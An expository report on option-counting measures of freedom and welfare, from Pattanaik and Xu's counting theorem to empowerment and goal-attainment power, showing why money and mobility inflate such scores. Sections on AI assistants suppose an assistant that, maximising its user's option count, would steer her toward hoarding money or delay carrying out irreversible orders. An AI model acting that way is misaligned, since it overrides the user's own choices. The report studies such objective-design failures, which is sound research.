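# Money and mobility as universal means in option-counting welfare measures

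## What do option-counting measures count?

An option-counting measure scores a person's situation by the number or variety of outcomes the person could bring about from it. The score doesn't depend on which outcome actually follows or, in the simplest versions, on what the person wants. Economists have used such measures since around 1990 to compare how much freedom of choice different situations offer. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed them as objectives for AI assistants, so that an assistant would increase what its user can do and let the user decide what to do. Money and the ability to move around raise a person's score unusually well because a person can use either to get many other things. Whether that result means anything for human welfare depends first on what the measures count.

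### Ranking opportunity sets

Suppose Marta can become either a baker or a nurse in one situation, but only a fisher in another. Each situation gives her an opportunity set, which is a set of mutually exclusive options from which she can choose exactly one. The first set may give her more freedom because it contains more options, but if she has long wanted to fish, only the second contains the job she would choose.

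How to rank sets of options depends on the purpose of the ranking. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how a person who prefers x to y should rank the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}, and find six defensible rankings. If only her final choice matters, {x} and {x, y} tie, since she takes x either way. If her tastes might change before she chooses, {x, y} ranks above {x}, which ranks above {y}. If the ranking concerns only freedom of choice, {x, y} ranks above both single-option sets, which tie even though she prefers x. Option counting grew out of this last approach.

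Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, worked out what a ranking by freedom alone has to look like. They imposed three axioms:

- Indifference between single-option sets: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. Having to bake is no freer than having to fish.
- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers strictly more freedom than either option alone.
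- Independence: take two sets and an option that belongs to neither. Adding the option to both sets leaves their ranking as it was, and so does removing it again.

They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three conditions. In that ranking, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size tie.

We can see why from Marta's three trades, baker (b), nurse (n) and fisher (f). Indifference ranks {b}, {n} and {f} equally. Strict monotonicity puts {b, n} above {b}, and therefore also above {f}, whatever Marta wants to be. By independence, adding b to both {n} and {f} preserves their tie, so {b, n} ties with {b, f}. Adding f to both {b} and {n} likewise makes {b, f} tie with {n, f}, so all the pairs are level. Since {b, n} ranks above {b}, adding f to both puts {b, n, f} above {b, f}, and hence above every other pair. The seven possible sets are therefore ranked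 on three levels, according to how many options they contain. The same steps, swapping an option or adding one, extend the result to sets of any size.

Pattanaik and Xu called their axioms plausible and the rule that follows from them "naive", so a reader can take the theorem as an argument for counting or as a warning about the axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to test which one is responsible for the counting rule. If an extra option need only not reduce freedom, instead of strictly increasing it, just one other ranking satisfies the axioms, the trivial one that treats all sets as equal. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, the axioms also allow rules that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any above it. Those rules still count options, so the axiom responsible is indifference between single-option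 sets.

The economist Amartya Sen attacked this axiom. Barberà and colleagues relay his example of two people going home, one who has to hop on one leg and one who has to walk normally. Each has one option, and Sen thought it absurd to credit them with exactly the same effective freedom. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, recall Pattanaik and Xu's own worry about strict monotonicity. If someone who can already travel in a blue car gains the option of a red one, the count goes up by a full option. Later writers have amended the rule to deal with both complaints, but the plain count remains the usual starting point.

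### From options to bits

Marta's trades were already listed, but most of what a person can do takes time and several steps. Measures from computer science therefore start from the reachable set, the set of states of the world a person can get to from the present state within a given time. It is an opportunity set whose options are later states. For example, a person with a bicycle has a larger reachable set over an hour than a person with a broken ankle.

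Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures the size of the reachable set while allowing for chance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. The idea comes from communication engineering, where the capacity of a channel is the greatest rate at which a sender can reliably get information through it. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel in which the person's action is the message sent and the later state of the world is the message received.

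Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, set out the formula. Let $A$ be the action and $S$ the later state. The entropy $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$ measures how uncertain an observer is about the state beforehand, and $H(S|A)$ measures the uncertainty left over once the observer knows the action. The difference between them is the mutual information of action and state. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take, over all the ways in which the person might choose actions:

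$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)}\,[H(S) - H(S|A)]$$

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on what a person could do. Someone who sits still all day has as much of it as a neighbour with the same options who never stops moving.

In a deterministic world, the formula depends only on the number of reachable states. Suppose $k$ states are within reach and each action leads to exactly one of them. The action then determines the state, so $H(S|A) = 0$ and only $H(S)$ remains to maximise. Entropy is greatest, at $\log_2 k$, when all $k$ states are equally likely. The person can make them equally likely by picking one action for each state and choosing each of those actions with probability $1/k$. So $\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 k$, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of distinguishable outcomes, so eight outcomes give three bits and sixteen give four.

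Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an open grid that can move up, down, left or right. Its four actions lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. Two moves in a row allow sixteen sequences but only nine different end squares, or about 3.2 bits, because some sequences, such as up-then-left and left-then-up, finish in the same place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that covers the whole path and not only its end, so the same two moves give sixteen distinguishable paths, or 4 bits.

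The score falls when chance affects the outcome of a choice. A ticket machine with one button for each of two towns gives the traveller 1 bit if it always prints the right ticket. If it prints the wrong one a tenth of the time, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. If it prints a ticket at random, the capacity is zero, although both towns are still possible destinations.

Empowerment in a deterministic world ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, with later states in place of options, because the logarithm preserves order. But the logarithm changes the spacing, so going from one outcome to two adds a whole bit, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds roughly a thousandth of a bit. Suppes (1996) had already brought entropy into the economists' discussion in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, arguing that freedom and uncertainty are connected.

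Before any counting, somebody still has to decide what makes two states different. Salge and colleagues point out that if the calculation considers only an agent's location, empowerment depends only on where the agent can go. In their experiments in a simulated world of blocks, they considered only the location at the end of each sequence of actions. They describe deterministic empowerment in general as "a mobility or reachability measure". The red car and the blue car are a problem here too, because a description of the world that includes paint colours counts each colour of car a person could get as a separate outcome.

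### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with anyone's ability to attain a goal. A prisoner with ten coins can lay them out heads or tails in 1,024 patterns, which makes ten bits of empowerment if the description of the world includes the coins. Marta, who can choose among eight trades, has three bits if the description includes only trades. The prisoner's higher score does not mean that the prisoner is better placed than Marta.

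Their alternative, goal-attainment power, starts from a goal family: a list of possible goals, each of which is simply a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. For each goal $g$ they define a capability $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person would attain $g$ if she were pursuing it. If the goal already holds, $C_g = 1$. If the process has ended without it, $C_g = 0$. In every other case $C_g$ equals a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, times the expected value of $C_g$ one step later. The probabilities come from a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, so the measure can allow for people who overlook things or make mistakes. Empowerment cannot, because it maximises over everything the person might conceivably do. The capabilities then go into one sum:

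$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, so the measure favors reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose one person can attain either of two goals for certain, while another has an even chance at whichever of four goals she pursues. With $\zeta = 1$, both sums equal 2 and both people score 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the first person still scores 1 bit, but the second person's four goals contribute a quarter each, so her sum is 1 and her score is zero.

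If a person can attain each of $k$ goals for certain and none of the others, $k$ terms equal 1, the rest vanish, and $I = \log_2 k$. It is the same count in the same unit, with goals where the states were. (Strictly this needs $\gamma = 1$, which Heitzig and Potham exclude and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$, a certain goal one step away contributes 0.81 instead of 1.)

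The resemblance to the 1990 theorem extends beyond the logarithm to the axioms from which Heitzig and Potham derive their formula. One axiom, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. This repeats the theorem's indifference between single-option sets, so Sen's complaint about hopping and walking applies equally here. Heitzig and Potham can reply that the goal family determines which goals are counted. A family concerned with work, food and company would give the prisoner's coins no weight, while one that treats every state of the world as a separate goal would count them all. Their only formal requirement is that every state belong to at least one goal, which is weak, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the goals.

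The two measures can disagree badly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things no goal depends on, instead of one that would let the person attain every goal she might have. They also simulated random one-step environments that were not designed to produce this conflict. The scores they compared were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

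### Why leave out what the person wants?

All these measures are attractive because they don't require anyone to find out what a person wants. This is central to Heitzig and Potham's case. They argue that people's goals change, often can't be identified from behaviour, and can be predicted only with uncertainty, so an assistant that acts on a guess about the user's goal may act on a wrong one. The alternative they have in mind is the assistance game, in which the AI system learns a person's utility function by interacting with her, which presupposes that she has a stable one. Measuring goal-attainment power requires only a model of how the world works and how people would act given different goals. Heitzig and Potham call it a "working hypothesis" that such an objective is enough to make an AI system both safe and useful.

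In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, Suppes argued for something similar when a person decides for herself. He thought it reasonable, in many decisions, to maximise later freedom of choice instead of current expected utility. One could object that a rich enough utility function would already include the value of keeping options open, but Suppes doubted that people have one. When they maximise at all, he wrote, they do it "in some local and fragmentary fashion".

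A mathematical argument also supports counting options, but it assumes complete ignorance of people's preferences. Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes and Marta is equally likely to have any order of preference over them. Then a set of $k$ options contains her favourite with probability $k/n$. Basteck and Lojkine prove more generally that, under this assumption, a larger set gives better prospects at every level of the preference order. So when we know nothing about a person's preferences, counting her options also ranks her prospects. But we always know something about people's preferences. If every order were equally likely, half of people would rather hop home than walk, and we know that they wouldn't. Foster concludes that counting is hard to fault when no other information exists, but that once information about preferences is available, the burden of proof falls on those who would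 ignore it.

Freedom and welfare are different things. Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master, who may live well without any power, and Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the value of freedom in itself, not with its usefulness for getting what one wants. Using a count of options to measure how well a person's life is going requires a further step that the theorem does not justify. The argument from random preferences is one way to justify it, but only to the extent that the preferences are really unknown.

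People still use the count. Basteck and Lojkine, who treat it as the standard numerical ranking of opportunity sets, apply it to voting and to the allocation of objects. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter has two outcomes open to her and any other voter has one, so the expected size of a voter's opportunity set is 1 plus the probability that she is decisive. Transport planners count the destinations that people can reach within a given travel time. Researchers have also tried empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, with the user's actions as the input to the channel.

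In each of these uses, something that opens many outcomes raises the score more than something that opens one. A nursing licence lets Marta nurse. Savings large enough to pay for any training course would let her nurse, bake or mend engines, and cheap transport to the next three towns would add whatever work is available there. Such resources are universal means, which help with a very wide range of ends because a person can convert them into many other things. Salge and colleagues list accumulating money, staying healthy and becoming the leader of a gang among the seemingly unrelated drives that empowerment research was meant to bring under one formula.

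## Why does money raise the score so much?

Money is the easiest universal means to analyse because prices determine exactly what it can buy. A person's opportunity set is every combination of goods she can afford on her budget. An option-counting measure scores the budget by the number of these combinations, which grows much faster than the budget.

### Counting what a budget can buy

Suppose a shop sells loaves, candles and notebooks at one coin each, and Marta has ten coins. (This example was made up for this report.) A bundle is a list of how many she buys of each, such as four loaves, one candle and no notebooks. She doesn't have to spend everything, so she can choose any bundle of ten items or fewer.

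We can count the bundles by laying the ten coins in a row and putting three dividers among them. The coins before the first divider go on loaves, those between the first and second go on candles, those between the second and third go on notebooks, and any after the third stay in Marta's purse. Each arrangement corresponds to exactly one bundle. The row has thirteen places and the dividers take up three of them, so there are $\binom{13}{3} = 286$ bundles, or 8.16 bits.

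With twenty coins, the same method gives $\binom{23}{3} = 1{,}771$ bundles, or 10.79 bits. Doubling Marta's money multiplies her options by more than six. Suppose instead that she has no coins and ten loaves, which she can't resell. She can keep any number from zero to ten and throw the rest away, which makes 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits. Ten coins, the price of the loaves, gave her 26 times as many options.

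In general, $m$ coins and $n$ goods at price 1 give $\binom{m+n}{n}$ bundles. When $m$ is much larger than $n$, this is close to $m^n/n!$, so the number of bundles grows roughly as the budget to the power $n$. In bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{m+n}{n} \approx n\log_2 m - \log_2 n!$$

Doubling the budget $m$ adds $n$ to the right-hand side. With two goods, the affordable bundles fill a triangle, and doubling the budget doubles both its base and its height, so its area goes up fourfold. With three goods, they fill a pyramid, whose volume goes up eightfold. Each further good adds another dimension, which doubles the increase again.

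The figure of $n$ bits is an upper limit. With three goods, going from 10 coins to 20 added 2.63 bits instead of 3, while going from 100 to 200 would add 2.96. The gap is wide when there are more kinds of goods than coins. With a hundred goods, going from 10 coins to 20 adds about 29 bits instead of 100, though this is still far more than the three-bit maximum for three goods. Most shoppers are in something like this position, since even a modest supermarket sells thousands of products.

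Economists have a version of this result for goods that people can buy in any quantity, including fractions. The affordable bundles form a solid shape, and *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (Xu, 2004) showed that three axioms lead to ranking budgets by the volume of that shape. With a budget $m$ and prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the volume is $m^n/(n!\,p_1 \cdots p_n)$, so here too doubling the budget adds $n$ bits, and the figure is exact.

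*The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets* disputes "one and a half" of Xu's axioms and proposes measuring a budget by distance instead of volume. The distance runs along a line from the point where the person buys nothing to the farthest point she can afford. The line's direction fixes the proportions of goods in a reference basket, so the distance is in effect the number of such baskets the budget can buy.

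The two methods can rank towns differently. Without the notebooks, ten coins give an area of 50 in Marta's town and 125 in a town where a loaf costs a fifth of a coin and a candle costs two coins. But if the reference basket is one loaf and one candle, ten coins buy five baskets in Marta's town and only about four and a half in the other. Doubling the budget always doubles the number of baskets, which adds one bit however many goods there are. So money raises the score on either method, but by $n$ bits per doubling only if every different bundle counts as a different outcome.

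The German sociologist Georg Simmel described the same advantage without the arithmetic in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). He considered money the purest example of a means because its only use is in exchange. He argued that a sum of money is therefore worth more than any one thing it can buy, since its holder can also choose among all the other things. Comparing Marta's 286 bundles with 11 outcomes measures that extra value, provided that every bundle is worth counting.

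### Keeping money for later

Marta's ten coins can also buy things tomorrow. If we treat a loaf today and a loaf tomorrow as different goods, two days of shopping offer six goods, and ten coins can buy $\binom{16}{6} = 8{,}008$ bundles, or 12.97 bits. If the coins expired at midnight, she could buy only 286 bundles. Doubling her money adds 4.85 bits over two days, compared with 2.63 over one day. Longer horizons add more goods, so money that keeps its value has an advantage over a voucher and over most food.

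Economists were interested in this advantage well before anyone counted bundles. Tjalling Koopmans wrote about it in 1964 in *On Flexibility of Future Preferences*. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a Pontifical Academy of Sciences meeting, describes his work as an attempt to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". The flexibility could be about which goods a person gets or how she spreads the same goods over time.

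Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose an opportunity set now and one object from it later. He assumed that a person finds any set at least as good as each of its subsets, and allowed her to prefer two sets combined to either one alone. That second preference would be odd in someone who already knew what she would pick. Kreps proved that such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. If taste $s$ has probability $p_s$ and $u_s(x)$ is the value of object $x$ to someone with that taste, we can write the value of a set $A$ as:

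$$V(A) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Suppose Marta has one coin and will want either a loaf or a candle tomorrow, with equal probability. The one she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. If she buys either today, she gets 7 on average. If she keeps the coin until she knows, she gets 10. Flexibility is therefore worth 3, but only because she expects to learn which one she wants. If she expected to learn nothing by tomorrow, waiting would gain her nothing. If she expected a hint that is right three-quarters of the time, waiting would get her 8.5 on average, so flexibility would be worth 1.5.

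In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information a person expects to receive. They use this link to explain why people hold liquid assets, which can be turned into other things quickly and cheaply. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) applies similar reasoning to investments that firms can't undo. A firm should wait as long as the expected value of the information it gains exceeds the cost of deferring the project, and then go ahead. Similarly, Marta should buy the loaf now if going without bread for a day would be a loss of more than 3 to her.

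### Why a maximiser might never spend

These economists all explain why someone would hold money for a while, but counting options gives a reason to hold it indefinitely.

Suppose Marta spends four of her ten coins on loaves. She can still throw loaves away or buy more things with her other six coins, but she can no longer use the four she spent to buy candles or notebooks. Her options fall from 286 to 196, or from 8.16 bits to 7.61. After she eats the loaves, she has 84 options, or 6.39 bits. If she instead spends two coins a day and consumes what she buys that day, her morning scores are 8.16, 7.37, 6.39, 5.13, 3.32 and finally 0. A neighbour who starts with ten coins and buys nothing scores 8.16 every morning.

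This happens with every purchase that a person can't reverse, because every option she has afterwards was already within her reach before. Some purchases open up new options. A nursing course lets Marta earn more, and enough food keeps her alive to spend the rest. A maximiser would make those purchases, but would then have no reason to spend the extra money on things she only enjoys.

The problem comes from recalculating the score at each date. A single score taken on the first morning counts every plan for spending the coins, so it is the same whichever plan Marta follows. But an assistant that chooses its actions day by day to keep its user's score high from then on has a reason to prefer the neighbour's way of life.

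Kreps's account avoids this problem. Once Marta knows that she wants a loaf, the candle adds nothing to the value of her coin, and she may as well buy the loaf. Counting options still gives the coin full credit for the candle, even though she knows she doesn't want it. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to people who decide each period how much to consume and save. The values in that paper satisfy Bellman equations, in which the value of a situation is what the person gets now plus the value of the situation she is in next. Counting options at each date leaves out what she gets now and keeps only the value of her next situation.

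Simmel's miser enjoys money as pure possibility and never spends it, because each purchase would give up all the alternatives for one object, which might disappoint him. Simmel thought this distorted money's role by putting the means in place of the ends. If a score falls with each purchase, the miser gets the highest score possible for a given income.

Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Goal-attainment power depends on the assistant's behaviour, so coins that an assistant would never let Marta spend add nothing to her score. They expect an assistant to delay carrying out irreversible orders somewhat, since this leaves the person with her decision for longer, but to obey eventually, because otherwise she couldn't attain the goal at all. In one of their examples, where the user gives a mistaken order a tenth of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the assistant asks for confirmation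 once and then acts.

So Marta would get her loaves if she ordered them, but ordering them still does not raise her score. The measure gives a lot of weight to being able to spend and almost none to spending. With the same discount factor and $\zeta = 2$, the goal of having a candle contributes about 0.98 to her sum if she is certain to have one a step after deciding to, and 1 if she already has it. Buying the candle with her last coin therefore adds about 0.02 to her sum, but it reduces the contributions of the loaf and the notebook to zero.

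### Paying other people to choose

In the three-good shop, each additional coin adds less to the score than the one before. Marta's eleventh coin adds 0.35 bits, and her 101st adds 0.04. The score grows logarithmically, so multiplying a fortune by a thousand adds about 30 bits, whatever its starting size.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that money can raise the score much more than this. In a footnote to their example of an assistant dividing a resource between two people, they say that a person's bits might plausibly grow linearly with money if she can use it to pay others "to make independent choices" in her favour. One of their axioms explains why. If a person takes part in two situations that don't affect each other, and her goals are combinations of a goal in each, her power in the two together is the sum of her power in each. Independent choices multiply the number of outcomes, so they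 add bits.

Suppose that each of Marta's coins hires one person for a day, and that she can have that person bake, make candles, bind notebooks or do nothing. That is four outcomes, or 2 bits, per coin. Ten people in ten different villages can produce $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns of activity, or 20 bits. In the shop, she also had four choices for each coin, since she could keep it or spend it on one of three goods. But it made no difference which coin bought which loaf, so over a million patterns gave only 286 different bundles.

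| Coins | Bits from bundles of three goods | Bits from one independent hire per coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.16 | 20 |
| 20 | 10.79 | 40 |
| 40 | 13.59 | 80 |

Which column better describes real money depends on which outcomes one counts as different. If Marta hires bakers because she wants bread, and doesn't care who baked it, the first column applies. If she is running ten unrelated projects, the second is closer. The straight line also holds only if she can keep finding willing workers without wages rising, and can direct them all. A worker who follows his own judgement adds to her power only to the extent that he knows what she wants and does it.

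Whether the score grows logarithmically or linearly with money affects comparisons between rich and poor. If growth is logarithmic, a person with a thousand times as much money as another scores higher by a fixed number of bits, however much the poorer person has, whereas linear growth makes the richer person's score a thousand times as high. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would prefer an equal split of the money in either case, because their way of adding up power across people gives the most weight to those with the least power.

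### What the result depends on

In the example, Marta's shop sells everything at fixed prices and without fees, and bundles that differ in any way count as separate options. The result weakens if any of these assumptions fails.

Trading costs change the score most gradually. With ten loaves and no resale, Marta had 11 outcomes. If the shop bought loaves back at half price, she would have 91, or 6.51 bits, and if it bought them back at full price, she would have 286, the same as with coins. The cheaper something is to sell, the closer its score is to that of its price in cash. A house that takes a year and a large fee to sell therefore scores well below its cash price, even for someone who never intends to move.

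Fixed prices are a reasonable assumption for one person and a poor one for everybody at once. If all of Marta's neighbours also go from ten coins to twenty and the shop has no more goods to sell, prices will tend to double, and twenty coins at the new prices buy the same 286 bundles as before. If only her neighbours get richer and prices double anyway, her ten coins buy 56 bundles, and she has lost more than two bits without spending anything. An assistant that raises one user's income can count the gain in full. The same assistant working for a whole town can't add up the gains as if each user were the only one, at least for things in short supply, such as houses near the sea. (Even at the same prices, people don't all get the same use out of the same sum.)

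The description of the world matters more than either. If it records only whether Marta has any loaves, any candles and any notebooks, and not how many, there are just eight outcomes, or 3 bits. She can reach them all with three coins, so more money would add nothing. If the description instead records quantities and each good comes in two colours that it counts separately, ten coins give her 8,008 outcomes. A second day of shopping gave her the same number, though a choice of colours is surely worth less to her than being able to eat tomorrow.

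Counting goals instead of states doesn't remove this problem unless someone chooses broad goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, warn against treating each final state as a separate goal, partly because the resulting list causes problems when someone makes the world model more detailed. In their later paper, they list the choice of detail as one of the points where a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model. Money gains the most from fine detail because so many of the details are things people can buy.

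A person also has to be able to find the bundle she wants. Heitzig and Potham show that a longer menu can reduce goal-attainment power, because the measure allows for mistakes. In their model, a person is more likely to choose what suits her goal but sometimes picks something else, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how accurate she is. The best number of options for her is about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. At $\beta = 5$, she picks correctly more than 99% of the time from two options, but only 34% of the time from 286. With the same $\beta$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best number is about 147.

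If we apply this to Marta's shop and ignore discounting, ten coins give her 5.07 bits and twenty give her 3.41, so doubling her money lowers her measured power. This probably overstates the problem, because in the model she picks a whole bundle from a list of 1,771, while people shop one item at a time, which is much easier. Still, unlike the plain count, a measure that allows for human error may not rise with every coin.

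Finally, the goods have to be for sale. If the shop stops selling notebooks, ten coins give 66 bundles instead of 286, and the most that a doubling can add falls from three bits to two. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer listed many such cases, which he called blocked exchanges, including political office, criminal justice, exemption from jury duty, and love and friendship. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), separated goods that a purchase destroys from goods that people can buy but perhaps shouldn't. Friendship and the Nobel Prize belong to the first group, because a hired friend isn't really a friend and a bought prize would no longer be an honour. Kidneys belong to the second, because a bought kidney works as well as a donated one.

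Money can still dominate the score, even though goods of the first kind limit what it can do. Suppose Marta's friendships and her shopping are independent, so that their bits add up. Losing half of the outcomes open to her through friendship lowers her score by one bit. If her budget is large, a 26% increase in her money makes up for this loss when there are three goods to buy, and an increase of about 7% is enough when there are ten. The extra money restores her total by adding combinations of bread and candles she could buy, without bringing back any of the outcomes she lost through friendship.

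Goods of the second kind create the opposite problem, because every new market raises the buyers' scores. If Marta's shop adds a fourth good, her ten coins give her 1,001 possible bundles instead of 286, and the increase is the same whether the new good is soap or kidneys. Sandel worried that offering some things for sale changes what they are. The count does not reflect such a change unless someone includes it in the description of the world.

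Technology also changes what money can buy, and some writers on AI argue that systems able to replace human labour would greatly widen the range. Talent has been surprisingly hard to buy, because it takes some talent in a field to recognise it in others, the best people are scarce, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. An AI system that did the same work would have no preference of its own about what to work on, and its owner could copy it for anyone who paid for the computing power.

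If the argument is right, it strengthens the case for the right-hand column of the table, since linear growth requires independent helpers, and copies that work on separate tasks are independent. Most people would also have less to sell. Marta's nursing licence gives her options largely because hospitals pay nurses, so an assistant that expected hospitals to stop paying them would have even more reason to favour savings over training. The argument is weakest for things that more labour can't produce, such as land by the sea. People with more money to spend would probably bid up its price.

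## Why does mobility raise the score so much?

Mobility is the practical ability to change location, from daily travel to moving home. It raises the score mainly because someone who travels faster can go farther in every direction.

### The square of speed

Suppose Marta has a fixed time $T$ to get somewhere and can travel in a straight line in any direction. At speed $v$ she can reach any point within a distance $vT$, so her reachable area is $\pi v^2T^2$. Doubling her speed quadruples this area. If destinations are equally dense everywhere, she can reach four times as many, which adds 2 bits to her score.

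In 30 minutes on foot at 5 km/h, she can get 2.5 km away, so she can reach an area of about 20 square kilometres. In a car at 50 km/h, she can get 25 km away and reach about 1,960 square kilometres. That area is 100 times as large, so the car adds $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. In the shop with three goods, she would need at least 4.6 times as many coins for the same increase.

Doubling the speed adds 2 bits even when people can't travel in straight lines. In a town with a grid of streets, the reachable area is a diamond instead of a circle, but doubling the speed still quadruples it. Along a single road through a valley, doubling the speed only doubles the number of reachable destinations, which adds 1 bit. So the 2 bits come from the two dimensions of the map, just as $n$ goods gave $n$ bits for each doubling of money.

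Time spent parking reduces the car's advantage. If Marta spends ten of her 30 minutes parking and walking to and from the car, she can drive only 16.7 km, and the car adds 5.5 bits instead of 6.64. But the gain from speed adds up over trips. If she makes one trip on each of five evenings, and each different sequence of five destinations counts as a separate outcome, doubling her speed adds 10 bits.

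### Time geography

People usually have to be somewhere at the end of their free half-hour. The Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand built a theory around such constraints, which others later called time geography. Its usual starting point is Hägerstrand (1970), *What about people in Regional Science?* He drew a person's day as a path above a map, with height representing time. The path rises vertically while the person stays put and slopes while she travels. The space-time prism contains every point her path could pass through, given her top speed and where she has to start and finish. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* describes the theory as focusing on the constraints people face instead of predicting their choices, which is also how option counting works.

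Hägerstrand distinguished three kinds of constraint, which *Time Geographic Analysis* defines in its glossary. Capability constraints are biological, mental or instrumental limits, such as needing sleep or having no car. Coupling constraints arise when people and equipment have to come together at a given time and place, such as for a bakery shift. Authority constraints are the laws, social rules, financial barriers and power relationships that control access to places.

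Suppose Marta leaves work at five and has to be home, 10 km away, by six. She can pass through a place on the way only if the distance from work to that place, plus the distance from there to home, is no more than she can travel in an hour. These places fill an ellipse with her work and her home as its two foci. If she can cover a distance $L$ in the time available and the two fixed points are $d$ apart, its area is:

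$$\frac{\pi}{4}\,L\sqrt{L^2-d^2}$$

At 10 km/h she can only go straight home, so the area is zero. At 15 km/h it is 132 square kilometres, and at 30 km/h it is 666, five times as much. Doubling her speed therefore adds 2.3 bits, more than the 2 bits she would gain if she worked at home, because the trip home uses up much of the hour. Stopping takes time too. If she wants to swim for half an hour, she can't use a pool anywhere at 15 km/h, but at 30 km/h she can use any pool in an area of 132 square kilometres.

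Possible routes multiply in a similar way. *Dynamic traffic resources allocation under elastic demand of users with space-time prism* (2018) describes a traveller crossing a small network where most links take one time step. If the trip has to end by step 2, there is one possible trajectory. There are five (2.3 bits) if it can end by step 3, and fifteen (3.9 bits) if it can end by step 4. The number falls if the traveller must visit a facility that is open at only one step.

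Ecologists use the same ellipses to estimate the home ranges of tracked animals. *A survey and a new selection criterion for statistical home range estimation* (2018) notes that the method clearly overestimates the range, because it includes everywhere an animal could have gone between two sightings. An option-counting measure is meant to include those places.

### What planners count

Planners call the ease of reaching destinations accessibility. Hansen (1959), in *Accessibility and Residential Growth*, defined it as the potential of opportunities for interaction, and used it to estimate where a city's new housing would go. His measure adds up the opportunities in every place, giving less weight to those that take longer to reach:

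$$A_i = \sum_j O_j\,f(C_{ij})$$

Here $O_j$ is the number of opportunities at place $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the travel time from $i$ to $j$, and $f$ is the weight. The simple count is a special case in which the weight is 1 up to a time limit and 0 beyond it. Owen, Liu and Lind (2025), in *Access Across America*, trace most current measures back to Hansen's sum and warn that the choice of $f$ greatly affects the result. When they rank cities, they count a job less than ten minutes away about 55 times as much as one 50 to 60 minutes away.

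The score still grows with the square of speed when destinations are weighted by travel time. If destinations are equally dense everywhere and Marta's speed doubles, four times as many fall within each one-minute band of travel time. The weight for each band stays the same, so the weighted sum also quadruples.

Transport economists often prefer the logsum, which comes from models of how people choose between options:

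$$L = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln \sum_j e^{\mu V_j}$$

$V_j$ is the value of going to destination $j$, minus the cost of getting there, and $\mu$ is larger when a person's choices follow these values more closely. Apart from a constant, the logsum is the expected value of the best destination when each destination's value is $V_j$ plus a random term that the modeller can't observe. This makes it similar to Kreps's formula, which averages the value of the best option over a person's possible tastes.

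If there are $k$ destinations with the same value $V$, the logsum is $V + (\ln k)/\mu$, which again includes the logarithm of the count. The two measures differ when destinations are unequal. With $\mu = 1$, one swimming pool worth 10 to Marta gives a logsum of 10. A second pool just as good raises it to 10.69, while a second pool worth only 4 raises it to 10.002. The plain count adds a full bit in both cases. But the logsum has a problem similar to the one with red and blue cars. In the simplest model, painting half of a town's buses a different colour creates a new option and raises the score. Modellers avoid this by grouping similar options together.

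### Jobs within reach

*Access Across America*, a yearly study of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States, reports how many jobs a typical worker can reach from home within various times. Jobs serve partly as a stand-in for other destinations, since a restaurant is both a workplace and somewhere to eat. Owen, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the 2023 driving figures for someone leaving at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday. Driving twice as long takes a person as far as driving twice as fast, so these figures allow a rough test of the square law.

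| Area | Jobs within 30 minutes | Jobs within 60 minutes | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,249,772 | 5,356,579 | 2.1 |
| Dallas | 1,296,396 | 3,383,802 | 1.4 |
| Las Vegas | 828,610 | 897,742 | 0.1 |

In New York, the gain is close to the predicted 2 bits. In Las Vegas, a second half-hour of driving adds almost nothing to the score, because the road leads into the desert. If the measure counted locations instead of jobs, the same half-hour would still add about 2 bits.

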